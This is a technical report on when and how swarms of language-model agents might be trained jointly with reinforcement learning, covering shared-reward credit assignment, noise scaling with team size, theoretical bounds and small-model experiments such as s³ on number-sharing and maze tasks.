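# When AI Agent Swarms Will Be Trained End to End: Obstacles, Incentives and Forecasts

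## What it means to train a swarm of AI agents end to end

An agent swarm is a group of AI agents that work on one task at the same time. Each agent runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers have built most swarms from finished models by writing a role and instructions for each agent and relying on what the models can already do. By 2025 some research groups were instead training agents as a team, adjusting the models according to how well the team performed, and more such work followed in 2026. In end-to-end training, also called joint training, every agent in the swarm learns from the team's final result. It is unclear when this will become the usual way to build a swarm, and any forecast depends on what counts as training a team.

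### Agents, swarms and harnesses

A common definition of agents is language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a phrase from an Anthropic article that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. The model reads its situation, calls a tool such as a web search or a code runner, reads the result, and repeats this until it has finished. The software around the model is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs, orchestrating tool calls and returning results. In a swarm, the harness also carries messages between agents, holds any files they share and sets the rules for creating new agents.

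Suppose a user asks whether bans on plastic bags have reduced litter. A lead agent receives the question and decides to look at Kenya, Rwanda, Bangladesh and California, which all have such bans. It creates a subagent for each place and gives it a short written brief. The subagents search at the same time, each in its own context, meaning the text the model has as input. Each sends back a one-page report, and the lead agent merges the four reports into one answer.

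A swarm saves time by running subagents in parallel. If the lead agent takes five minutes to plan and five to merge, and the subagents take 9, 10, 12 and 30 minutes, the swarm finishes in 40 minutes. A single agent doing the same steps in sequence would take 71. The swarm's speed depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another, which here consists of planning, the slowest subagent's work and merging.

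*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for lead agents, defines a swarm as a system in which an orchestrator creates subagents during a task, the subagents work in parallel, and the orchestrator combines their results. But not every team has a lead agent. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code distinguishes subagents, which return a result to the agent that called them, from agent teams, whose members share a task list and write to one another directly. This report uses "swarm" for both.

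### Learning from scored attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training program changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The training is outcome-based if the score depends only on the final result. Much of the work on swarms builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an outcome-based method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for single models solving mathematics problems.

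The method is simplest with one agent that answers the plastic-bag question alone. The training program runs the agent on the question several times. A language model picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ: one searches for beach surveys, another reads mostly newspaper articles. Each complete recorded attempt is a rollout. A grader scores the final answers, and the program turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than its siblings:

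advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Here are four made-up scores out of ten. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is about 1.87.

| Rollout | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +3 | +1.60 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | −1 | −0.53 |
| D | 3 | −2 | −1.07 |

The program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of rollout A more probable in the situations where the agent produced them. It makes the tokens of C and D less probable, pushing D's down about twice as strongly as C's. Rollout B has no effect. A rollout's advantage depends on how its score compares with the others in its group, so a score of 8 would earn a negative advantage if the other three rollouts scored 9. If all four scores were equal, the program would learn nothing from them, so some training programs discard such groups.

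Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. This is crude, because if the agent in rollout A made nine good searches and one pointless one, the update reinforces all ten. GRPO works because pointless searches turn up in bad rollouts as well as good ones, so their effects tend to cancel over many tasks. The older alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the eventual score from each point in the attempt. That network is typically about as large as the model itself, and it is hard to train well when the only score arrives at the end. GRPO uses the group's average instead of these predictions, which saves the memory the second network would take up but requires more attempts at each task. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to every question.

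Training a team instead of a single agent changes little in the arithmetic. A rollout is now the whole team's attempt, including the lead agent's plan, the four searches, the four reports and the merged answer. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026), a method for training teams of identical agents, keeps the GRPO calculation but compares whole teams instead of single responses. If the scores in the table belong to four teams of five agents, every token that any of the five agents wrote in rollout A receives +1.60. This is called a flat advantage because every agent receives the same number, with no estimate of who contributed what.

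The weakness is that training can reinforce mistakes. Suppose that in rollout A the Bangladesh subagent mistook the passing of a law for evidence of less litter, and the lead agent caught the error while merging. Training then reinforces both the subagent's error and the lead agent's catch. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent, and which of its actions, caused the final result. Comparing teams helps with this indirectly. As Jha and colleagues point out, behaviour common to successful and failed teams cancels out, leaving the behaviour that separates them.

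Someone also has to decide what counts as the team's result. With a lead agent, the natural choice is to grade the merged answer. Jha and colleagues, whose teams have no leader, count the team as successful if any member reaches the correct answer, and subtract a little for the tokens the team used. They reject adding up the members' scores because larger teams would score higher just for their size, and they reject averaging because it would reward each agent for being right by itself. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to act as a small company of agents, does add up the rewards that all agents collect. A sum makes more sense there because many of its tasks give rewards as the work proceeds, for instance by the share of software tests passed so far.

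Both projects train only on tokens that the model itself generated. Prompts, tool results and messages from other agents serve only as context. Training therefore changes the probability of the Kenya report's words only for the subagent that wrote them. The lead agent takes the report as input, as it would a web page. So "end to end" has a weaker sense here than it usually has in deep learning, where a correction computed at the output passes back through every connected part of the system. No correction passes from the lead agent through the report into the subagent, and only the team reward, one score for the final result, connects their training.

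### Four levels of training

Developers' approaches range from only writing prompts to training every agent. Most fall into four levels, and Zarov and colleagues sort earlier work in nearly the same way.

At level one, developers don't train the models to work as a team. The models have usually had plenty of reinforcement learning, but only as individuals. The developer turns them into a team by modular prompting, which means giving them written roles and instructions without changing any weights. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes how a user who keeps needing a security reviewer can write a text file with the reviewer's instructions, its tool permissions and optionally a choice of model. Claude Code then hands matching work to that reviewer. A level-one swarm can still improve with experience. Gao and colleagues extract lessons from past runs and insert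 them into the lead agent's context, which changes its behaviour without changing its weights.

Level one is also hard to verify from outside. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey with a cutoff in May 2026, found that the public material on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex described how their agents run in parallel but did not disclose whether they had been trained to coordinate. A product that appears to rely only on prompting may therefore contain a model trained to work in teams.

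At level two, the developer trains only the lead agent. The subagents' weights stay frozen, and their reports count as observations. The lead agent can learn that a brief naming the kind of evidence wanted brings back better reports than "research Kenya", but the Kenya subagent never gets better at research. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes one such system, Moonshot's Agent Swarm. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) covers another, AgentFlow, which splits an agent into a planner, a tool executor, a verifier and a solution writer, and trains only the planner.

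At level three, all agents learn, and the developer estimates their contributions separately. One way is to remove a contribution and see what happens. *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026) applies this to a team of speakers who describe what they see to a listener, who must then answer a question. Each speaker receives the team's advantage plus a second term, in proportion to

team reward − team reward with this speaker's message withheld

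In the plastic-bag example, the lead agent would merge the reports again without the one on Kenya. If the grade fell from 8 to 6, the Kenya subagent would get extra credit for the two points; if the grade rose, it would lose some credit. Doing this for every subagent adds four merges and four gradings per rollout. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) instead scores particular statements, requests for information and private answers, so a message containing one useful fact and some repetition is not given a single score.

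At level four, all agents learn from one team reward with a flat advantage, as in the five-agent version of the table. The level of training doesn't determine how the team is organized. Zarov and colleagues and Jha and colleagues both train at this level, but one team has a chief executive that hires specialists and the other has no roles.

The border between levels three and four is not sharp. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one team reward but normalizes it with a separate mean and standard deviation for each agent, computed over the steps in which that agent acted. Suppose the lead agent calls in a fact-checker only when reports conflict, and this happens once each in rollouts C and D. With the common mean of 5, the checker's tokens receive advantages of −0.53 and −1.07, so training discourages whatever it did, only because it appears in difficult cases. With the checker's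 own mean of 3.5, the same two scores give +1 and −1, so training favors what it did in C over what it did in D. The checker's advantages now differ from its teammates', even though nobody has estimated what it contributed.

This report counts levels three and four as end to end, provided that every agent's weights change and the team's final result enters every agent's score. Level two clearly does not count. Some methods are borderline. *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, for example, keeps its listener frozen, so strictly it does not qualify. The distinction matters for any forecast because laboratories could train their swarms at level two for years before they do so at level three or four.

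### One set of weights for the whole team

Training five agents usually means training one network. In the systems of Zarov and colleagues and Jha and colleagues, all agents are copies of one model, and only their contexts differ. The lead agent's context contains the user's question and the reports, while the Kenya subagent's contains its brief and its search results. Zarov and colleagues describe this as specialisation by context and not by weights. The training program can therefore pool the tokens that all five agents wrote, compute one update from them and apply it to the shared model. In the next rollout, every agent runs on the new weights.

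One drawback of sharing weights is that an update that helps the model plan may also change how it searches. The alternative is to give each agent its own weights. Feng and colleagues support both arrangements. With separate weights, an agent's tokens update only the model that produced them, and a developer can pair a large lead agent with small, cheap subagents. However, the training program must then store, serve and update several models.

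### The question of timing

Both versions of end-to-end training exist in published research. The question is when leading developers will routinely train the swarms they release this way. Today they might instead prompt the subagents or train only the lead agent.

Three obstacles slow the adoption of end-to-end training. Rollouts take a lot of compute and time, because a whole team must work through a task to the end for every scored attempt, sometimes for hours, and each task needs a group of attempts. The learning signal is noisy, because a single score serves as feedback on the tokens of many agents, and the noise grows with the size of the team. Prompting is also convenient, because a developer can reorganise a prompted swarm by editing a text file, or move it to a newer model without retraining.

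Developers still have two incentives to train agents together. Agents that have practised together may produce better results than the same number of agents following written instructions. They may also beat best-of-N, the usual comparison, in which N agents work without communicating and the developer keeps the best answer. The second incentive is speed, because training under a time limit can reward a team for dividing its work in a way that shortens the critical path, so the trained agents may finish sooner.

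## Theory: why a shared reward is harder to learn from

When a whole team receives one score, each agent's update depends partly on how well its teammates happened to do. A small model shows how quickly this noise grows with team size and which lessons it affects most.

### Noise and team size

Suppose that N agents work at the same time without seeing one another's work, and that each makes a single decision. The Kenya subagent from the plastic-bag example either looks for official statistics or reads newspaper articles, and at the start of training it does each half of the time. Its contribution to the team's score is

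contribution = 0.1 × choice + luck

where choice is +1 for the better option and −1 for the worse one. Luck stands for everything else, such as what the search engine happens to return. It averages zero and is large enough to give the contribution a standard deviation of 1. The other agents face decisions of the same kind, and the team reward is the sum of all N contributions.

Training has to discover that the better option is better. Methods such as GRPO push an agent towards what it did in proportion to the advantage. The team reward here averages zero, so there is no mean to subtract, and each rollout gives the estimate

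estimate = choice × team reward

The estimate averages 0.1 for any team size, because the teammates' contributions are independent of this agent's choice and cancel out over many rollouts. In a single rollout, however, they add noise. Variances of independent quantities add, so the estimate has a variance of almost exactly N, of which N − 1 comes from teammates. The signal-to-noise ratio (the average divided by the standard deviation) is therefore about 0.1/√N.

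This result holds when every agent has its own weights. If the agents share weights and all need to learn the same behavior, the training program adds up N estimates, and the signal grows to 0.1 × N. The sum of the N choices has a standard deviation of √N, and the program multiplies it by a team reward whose standard deviation is also √N, so the noise also grows in proportion to N. The ratio therefore stays at about 0.1.

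Exact credit would multiply each agent's choice by only that agent's own contribution. With shared weights, the signal would again be 0.1 × N, but the noise would be only √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio would improve by a factor of √N. The table gives the ratio for one rollout and, in brackets, roughly how many rollouts it takes for the signal to be twice the noise.

| Agents | Separate weights, team reward | Shared weights, flat advantage | Shared weights, exact credit |
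|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 (400) | 0.10 (400) | 0.10 (400) |
| 9 | 0.033 (3,600) | 0.10 (400) | 0.30 (44) |
| 100 | 0.01 (40,000) | 0.10 (400) | 1.0 (4) |

The middle column understates the problem because it does not account for tokens. A rollout with 100 agents uses about 100 times as many tokens as a rollout with one, but with a flat advantage it is no more useful for training. With exact credit, it would be as useful as 100 single-agent rollouts. The usual rescaling does not help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. For example, *s³*, the method of Jha and colleagues, averages the loss over each team's tokens so that large teams do not get more weight.

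Sharing weights also helps only with lessons that the agents have in common, such as "prefer official statistics", which is useful to every searcher. Only the lead agent needs to learn how to merge conflicting reports, and the searchers' tokens carry no information about that, so the noise for that lesson grows with N as it does with separate weights.

*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen et al., 2021) proves a more general version for agents with separate weights. It compares an agent that learns from the joint outcome with an idealized one that can average out its teammates' behaviour. The first agent's extra variance is at most N − 1 times a constant, which depends on how much one agent's action can change the expected reward and on how sensitive its behaviour is to its weights. The extra variance therefore grows at most linearly with the number of agents,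 and the simple model comes close to that limit because every teammate matters equally.

Measurements on language models fit this pattern fairly well. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) had several copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer school mathematics problems. A router picked one answer, and only that answer was graded. Ben-Gal and Tong compared the shared reward with an estimate of what the team would lose if one agent's answer were unavailable. For agents in one of the three roles, the estimate was 0.41 times as noisy as the shared reward in teams of three, 0.15 times in teams of six and 0.09 times in teams of nine. Exact credit in the additive model would give 0.33, 0.17 and 0.11. The systems are different enough that the close match may be partly coincidence, but the estimate clearly became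 less noisy relative to the shared reward as agents were added.

Less noise did not always mean better training. With three agents, Ben-Gal and Tong found no difference between the signals after seven runs of 500 updates each. With nine, they put identical copies of an agent in the same team, gave them the same answers and rewards, and let each learn from a different signal. The copy with individual credit beat the copy with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, four of ten shared-reward copies ended more than five percentage points below the untrained model, and none of the copies with individual credit did. But the nine agents never interacted, and the router chose among them at random. GRPO can also turn the reduction in noise into an increase. A related signal had 0.73 times as much noise as the shared reward under the plain update, but 1.92 times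 as much once they added GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

### What the additive model leaves out

The largest omission is that agents' actions often matter only in combination. Suppose the team succeeds only if all N agents choose correctly, and each is still choosing at random between two options. Nine agents succeed once in 512 attempts on average, and 100 agents succeed about once in 10³⁰. Even exact credit doesn't help, because when several agents make mistakes, correcting any one of them still leaves the team failing, so every agent's measured contribution is zero. Starting with better agents makes a large difference. If each agent is already right 95% of the time, nine agents succeed in 63% of attempts and 100 agents in about 0.6%, which is still often enough to learn from.

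Credit is also ambiguous when agents' results are valuable only in combination. Suppose one subagent finds how much litter Kenya had before its ban and another finds how much it had afterwards. The two figures together earn ten points, but either alone earns nothing. Removing either agent loses all ten points, so crediting each agent with the loss from its removal gives out twenty points for a ten-point result. Adding the agents one at a time gives nothing to the first and ten to the second. Ben-Gal and Tong proved that no fixed number per agent can account for the value of every possible subgroup unless the agents never interact. This is more of a problem for dividing credit exactly than for training, since several of the inconsistent credits still push the weights in the right direction on average.

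The model also assumes that luck is independent across agents. But copies of the same AI model tend to make the same mistakes, and a bad brief from the lead agent can mislead all of them at once. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of the task's difficulty, but not the effect of a bad brief in one attempt.

Grading on a fixed scale, such as zero to ten, adds another difficulty, because each agent's share of the score shrinks as the team grows while the grader's errors stay the same size. The middle column of the table is then no longer constant, and the ratio falls as N grows even when the agents share weights.

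### Long episodes and changing partners

The same arithmetic applies to the decisions within an episode. If nine subagents make 100 tool calls each, the final score reflects 900 decisions. When an agent is learning how to make just one of them, such as whether to trust a doubtful website, the other 899 add noise. If all 900 affect the score equally, the signal-to-noise ratio is 30 times lower than if the score depended on that decision alone, and training needs 900 times as many rollouts to compensate.

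The imbalance looks even worse when measured in tokens. A team of 100 agents that write 50,000 tokens each produces five million tokens, and a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information about all of them. Zhang argues informally that the signal for each decision weakens as episodes get longer, but gives no rate because it depends on the task. The token count probably overstates the problem, because most tokens in fluent text have no serious alternative and good habits recur. For example, every search in an episode provides feedback on how to phrase searches.

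Agents in a team also face a problem that a lone agent does not. Each one learns while its partners change, which is called non-stationarity. Suppose the Kenya subagent learns to write long, careful reports because the lead agent reads them closely. Meanwhile, the lead agent learns to skim because other subagents send it rambling reports. Each update was sensible given how the partner behaved during the rollout, but together they produce long reports that the lead agent only skims.

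*Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2026) lists non-stationarity among the problems that get worse with scale. It is worst when each agent treats the others as part of its environment and sees only part of the situation. Small updates and fresh rollouts limit the damage, because partners then change little between a rollout and the update based on it. Both add a lot of computing time when a rollout takes hours. Freezing the subagents and training only the lead agent removes the problem, which is one theoretical reason to expect developers to start there.

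### How many attempts a team needs

The noise calculation concerns one kind of update, so a cleverer algorithm might escape it. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005), showed that in some tasks no algorithm can. In their hardest case, n agents each choose once between two actions. One action is right and pays 1, and the other pays 0. The right action may differ from agent to agent, and the learner sees only the average payoff. To get within 0.05 of the best possible average, it needs at least

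(0.32n − 1.39) ÷ ln(n + 1)

attempts in the worst case, which is roughly linear growth in n.

The proof works by counting the policies a learner could end with. Each attempt returns one of n + 1 possible averages, so m attempts can produce at most (n + 1)^m different records. A learner that follows fixed rules can therefore end with at most that many policies. But there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of right actions, and any one policy does well on only a tiny fraction of them. With too few attempts, there is a pattern on which every policy the learner could have reached does badly. A similar bound holds for learners that randomize.

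Bagnell and Ng give the example of a city with 100,000 traffic lights, which might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. That figure ignores the formula's constant and logarithm. With both included, the minimum is about 2,800 days. For 100 agents the minimum is only seven attempts, and for nine agents the result is below one, so it sets no meaningful minimum. With a pass-or-fail score, the same counting argument raises the minimum for 100 agents to 45, because each attempt has only two possible outcomes. These numbers are still small compared with the rollouts in the table above. The theorem shows how the requirement grows, but real algorithms may need far more than the minimum.

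With local rewards, the number of attempts needed grows logarithmically with the number of agents instead of linearly. If every agent sees its own payoff, all n agents can learn something from the same attempt, and extra attempts serve mainly to ensure that none of them has been unlucky. The general version of this result requires that each agent directly affect only a limited number of neighbours, that the learner know who those neighbours are, and that some method of exploration reach every local situation often enough. The learner must still work out a good joint policy from its estimates, which can take a lot of computation.

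A local reward for the Kenya subagent would be a grade for its own report. This requires a grader that can tell a useful report from a merely polished one, and the reward may steer the agent away from what the team needs. Ben-Gal and Tong give an example in which a router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's otherwise. If both answers are correct, agent 1 adds nothing to the team's result. A rule that rewards only the chosen agent still gives agent 1 an average of 0.8, so training teaches it to get chosen. Bagnell and Ng found the same trade-off in a simulated computer network, where learning from local rewards was much faster but was not guaranteed to reach the best result for the whole network.

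The lower bound also depends on each agent having its own fact to learn. If 100 copies of one model all need to learn that official statistics are more reliable than newspapers, there is only one fact to learn, so the theorem does not apply. It is most relevant to teams of specialists with separate weights.

### When dividing a task makes learning easier

Dividing a task can also reduce how much there is to learn. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, Su and Wu (2026) compared one model that writes a whole answer with K specialists that write consecutive parts of it. They asked how many training examples are enough to learn, with high probability, a policy within a chosen margin of the best available one. Their analysis assumes bounded rewards, outputs of limited length, limited trainable parameters and behaviour that changes smoothly with those parameters. It also assumes the team's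 reward is the average of K rewards, one for each part.

If each part's reward depends only on that part, the hardest part determines how many examples suffice. With K equal parts, each needing 1/K of the trainable parameters, the requirement falls to about 1/K of the single model's. If later parts depend on earlier ones, early errors spread and the advantage can disappear. Leaving out minor terms, the team's requirement relative to the single model's becomes

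K² × (all specialists' parameters ÷ the single model's parameters)

If nine specialists had as many trainable parameters in total as the single model, their requirement would be 81 times as large. For their requirement to be smaller than the single model's, they would need fewer than 1/81 of its trainable parameters in total.

In an intermediate case, a developer treats a task as separable although it is not quite. Suppose the sum of separate grades can differ from the true grade by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer wants a policy that scores within 0.1 of the best one. By Su and Wu's formula, the advantage then survives only if the largest specialist has at most about 1/25 of the single model's parameters. At a discrepancy of 0.05, the guarantee fails entirely.

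The plastic-bag question has both independent and dependent parts. Research on Kenya and research on Rwanda are nearly independent, but the merged answer depends on all four reports. In small experiments, Su and Wu created independent parts by joining several mathematics questions and dependent parts by splitting a solution into thinking and solving. Teams of 1.5-billion-parameter models learned faster than a single model when the parts were independent and more slowly when they were dependent.

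There are good reasons not to read the K² factor as a forecast. Both formulas are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, and a larger upper bound does not prove that a team needs more. The gain from splitting comes from smaller specialists, so it does not carry over to a swarm whose members are all copies of one full-sized model. Most importantly, the proofs treat a policy's expected reward on each training task as known, which removes the luck within an attempt that makes a team reward noisy. The 1/K gain therefore concerns only how much the agents have to learn, and it is compatible with the linear growth in the lower bound, which comes from how little information the team's score provides.

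### Classical remedies

Researchers worked on credit assignment for teams long before language models. The oldest standard remedy is the difference reward, which is the team's score minus its score without a given agent. To get the second score for the agent that reported on Kenya, the lead agent merges the reports again without that one. Teammates' luck affects both scores, so it largely cancels out. The difference can be misleading, however, if the rest of the team would have adapted to the agent's absence.

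COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, leaves the agent in place and asks what else it might have done. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the team's reward from everyone's actions. The agent's advantage is then

predicted reward for its actual action − average predicted reward over its possible actions

with the teammates' actions held fixed and each alternative weighted by how often the agent would choose it. Kuba and colleagues proved that, if the critic is accurate, this removes the number of agents from their bound on the extra variance. What remains is the agent's own randomness, which can be large. In their example an agent usually picks an action worth 2 but has two rare alternatives worth 1 and 100. A baseline that gives more weight to the rare actions lowers the variance of the update from 1,015 to 673.

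VDN and its successor QMIX use value factorisation, which means they learn a value for each agent's options and combine these into a value for the team. VDN adds the individual values. QMIX learns a network to combine them, with the constraint that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. Each agent can then choose its own best option, and the combination is also the best for the team according to the learned values. The constraint is a poor fit when the right choice depends on what a partner is choosing at the same moment. If two subagents should cover different countries, "Kenya" is a good choice for one only if the other picks Rwanda.

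These methods suit games, where an agent picks from a short menu of moves. A language model's action may be a whole report, so a program cannot list the alternatives and has to sample some and run the rest of the task again for each. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) measures how noisy such comparisons are in language-model teams of two to ten agents. With n sampled alternatives and B continuations in total, the noise variance of one estimated advantage is

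σ²n² ÷ (B(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the final reward once an alternative is fixed. The measured noise agreed with *The Trace Is the State*'s formula to within 9%. With four alternatives and two continuations of each, the variance is still two thirds of σ². Eight continuations thus buy a rather rough estimate for one decision, and a team makes hundreds.

A further problem arises in swarms that create their own members, because the record shows everything a new subagent did but not how the task would have gone without it. Zhang points out that ordinary rollouts from the same starting point cannot reveal the effect of the lead agent's decision to create that subagent unless some of them do not create it or the developer makes further assumptions. This helps explain the appeal of a flat advantage, which needs no extra continuations or model of what might have happened. Zarov and colleagues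 use a flat advantage at much larger scale.

### Evidence from games

Experience with games suggests that a team reward can be good enough. The main test was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit and the whole side shares a reward. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt et al., 2020) trained agents with PPO. Each agent's prediction network saw only what that agent could see, and the method did not estimate any agent's individual contribution. It matched or beat leading methods designed for teams, including QMIX, on many of the battles.

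Yu and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games*. They also tested PPO on simulated football, the card game Hanabi and simple movement tasks. PPO was competitive with the specialized methods in final results and usually in the amount of experience it needed. One version gave the prediction network information about the whole game during training, but still did not calculate separate credit for each agent.

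These results are strong evidence against the idea that teams cannot learn without explicit credit, but weaker evidence that a flat advantage will work for language-model swarms. StarCraft agents receive rewards throughout a battle, for damage and for defeated enemies, whereas a research swarm may get one grade after several hours. PPO's prediction network also removes noise that GRPO leaves in. After a teammate blunders, the network predicts a lower reward, and PPO judges later actions against that lower prediction. Simulating a battle also takes little enough compute that it can be repeated many times to average out much of the noise.

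Better credit assignment could still help PPO in the same games. Kuba and colleagues added their baseline to a multi-agent version of PPO and reported better performance. The potential gain evidently depends on the task. The baseline cut the variability of the gradient's size by two thirds on one StarCraft map, but by less than a tenth in a simulated robot controlled by six agents.

### Why the bounds do not give a date

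A worst-case bound describes the hardest task of a certain type, but developers can choose to train on tasks that the team already completes some of the time. They also start from models that can search, write and follow a brief. Unlike the learner in the traffic-light theorem, which starts with no information about any light, a pretrained agent already has most of the behavior it needs, and joint training may need to change only a little of it.

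A shared reward slows learning but doesn't prevent it. In the additive model, a lesson specific to one agent in a team of nine takes nine times as many rollouts as it would if that agent's contribution were visible. If a laboratory's compute for such training doubled every year and nothing else improved, it would take a little over three years to make up for a factor of nine, and nearly seven for a factor of 100. Better credit assignment would shorten the wait, as would training small teams and deploying large ones, if what the small teams learn carries over.

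Developers don't need an efficient training signal, as long as the benefit justifies the cost. Prompting doesn't update a model's weights, so even inefficient joint training can be the better choice if it teaches agents something that instructions cannot. Experiments would have to show whether it does, and the benefit could be large or small enough to matter more than a ninefold difference in efficiency.

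## Controlled experiments: small models trained as teams

To test directly whether joint training teaches agents anything that instructions don't, researchers can train several groups of agents from the same starting model, only some of them jointly, and compare the results. They can afford this only with small models. The most thorough comparison, the s³ study (Jha et al., November 2026), used two of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

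### How s³ trains a team

During training, an s³ team has four agents with shared weights and no leader, roles or turn order. Each agent can generate up to 8,192 tokens. The agents work at the same time, and each can message one teammate or all of them, but doesn't have to. When a message arrives, the harness adds a notice to the recipient's context, and the recipient decides whether to open it. The harness requests text in pieces of at most 1,024 tokens so that one agent's long output cannot hold up the others.

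Every agent receives the same reward:

reward = success × (1 − 0.25 × tokens generated ÷ tokens allowed)

Success is 1 if any agent reaches the correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and both token counts cover the whole team. A successful team receives a reward of 0.875 if it uses half its token allowance and 0.75 if it uses all of it. A failed team receives 0, however few tokens it used. Jha and colleagues penalize token use only when a team succeeds, because penalizing it after failures would reward failing teams for giving up early.

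Eight teams attempted each problem independently, and each team learned from a flat advantage. Training lasted 200 updates. Jha and colleagues also trained solo agents on one of their two tasks. Each update included 512 solo attempts at the same problems, one for each agent in 128 teams of four, with the same token allowance per agent. The tests compared the trained teams with best-of-N using copies of the solo agent, so a team could not win just by having more practice or more tokens. They used 32 new problems, with six attempts at each, and teams of up to 16 agents.

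### Combining private numbers

In the first task, each agent receives a number from 1 to 99, written in words, and the team must list all the numbers in ascending order. Best-of-N cannot solve this, because an agent working alone can only guess its teammates' numbers.

Let q be the chance that one number gets from one agent to another correctly, which includes sending it, reading it and writing it down. An agent that needs N − 1 numbers gets all of them with probability q^(N−1). Any of the N agents could be the one that succeeds, so

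chance of success ≤ N × q^(N−1)

If q is 0.5, the limit is 50% for four agents, 6% for eight and 0.05% for sixteen. A larger team therefore needs more reliable communication to do as well as a small one. The formula is of little use for small teams when q is high. At q = 0.9, the limit stays at 100% up to 34 agents, although a given agent's chance of collecting everything falls from 73% in a team of four to 21% in a team of sixteen.

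The 0.6-billion-parameter model improved from 1.6% to 93.2% with training. It had little to learn from at first, because only about 3% of the teams succeeded in the first 20 updates, and a group of eight teams that all fail doesn't change the weights. At that rate, only about seven of the 32 problems in each update would have produced at least one successful team.

During the first 100 updates, teams in which every agent broadcast its number exactly once succeeded 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged direct messages about the same problem. By the end of training, about 80% of teams used one broadcast per agent, and the share of agents that checked their inbox before sending their own number had fallen from 20% to 0.4%. A flat advantage was enough to teach this despite the noise that teammates add, probably because all four agents had to learn the same behavior and shared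 their weights.

Training made a weak model follow its instructions reliably. The model did not have to invent the method, since the prompt included an example of a broadcast. Most of the remaining failures were copying errors. In 71% of the teams that failed late in training, an agent had received every number but still submitted a wrong one.

Jha and colleagues also trained two kinds of team that could exchange messages but learned from a different signal. One kind imitated everything successful teams had done, including their useless messages, and reached 34.9%. In the other, each agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct, and the teams reached 12.5%.

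Individual rewards created a social dilemma. An agent's own number helps only its teammates, so sending it brings the agent no reward. Late in this training, agents that never sent a message were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did, so training favoured silence even though the silent agents' teams succeeded about six points less often. The agents do not seem to have chosen silence by reasoning about rewards, because the silent ones mentioned rewards or credit in only 1% of their turns. Many had planned to share their number, but a notice interrupted them before they sent it, and they turned to their inbox.

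A subagent in a lead-agent swarm is in a similar position. The report on Kenya's plastic-bag ban is useful only to the agent that merges the reports, so the subagent that writes it needs a reward based on either the merged answer or a separate grade for the report.

The skill carried over to somewhat larger teams. With eight agents, twice as many as in training, s³ solved roughly 55% of problems, compared with 2% for the strongest alternative. Its lead shrank to 18 percentage points with twelve agents, and every method struggled with sixteen. Communication also seems to have become less reliable as teams grew. If one agent did all the collecting, the success rates at four and eight agents would imply that q fell from about 0.98 to 0.92. So a developer could train small teams and deploy slightly larger ones, but this experiment doesn't show that skills learned in teams of four would carry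 over to teams of a hundred.

### Searching a tree of rooms

In the second task, the agents look for the exit from a maze. Each junction has three doors leading deeper, and junctions are ten moves apart. After three levels there are 27 end rooms, one of which is the exit. The shortest route takes 30 moves. A complete search takes up to 780, usually more moves than a single agent can make. Each agent explores its own copy of the maze, and the team succeeds when any of them finds the exit.

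Best-of-N does well here. If one agent succeeds with probability p, then

chance that at least one of N succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Near the end of training, a solo agent found the exit in 38.7% of attempts. At that rate, the formula gives 86% for four agents, 95% for six and 98% for eight. The measured figure for four was lower, at 80.2%. One likely reason is that some mazes are harder than others, so the copies tend to fail on the same ones.

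The 1.7-billion-parameter model could barely do this task, so most versions began with 50 updates of supervised training on demonstrations. In these demonstrations, four scripted explorers announced which branch they were entering and reported the branches they had finished. The solo learner was trained on searches of the same mazes without messages. The table gives success rates for four agents on the new mazes.

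| Version | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, with messages (s³) | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Team reward, no messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Solo training, best-of-four | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Team reward, no demonstrations | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Solo training, no demonstrations | 12.0% | 15.1% |

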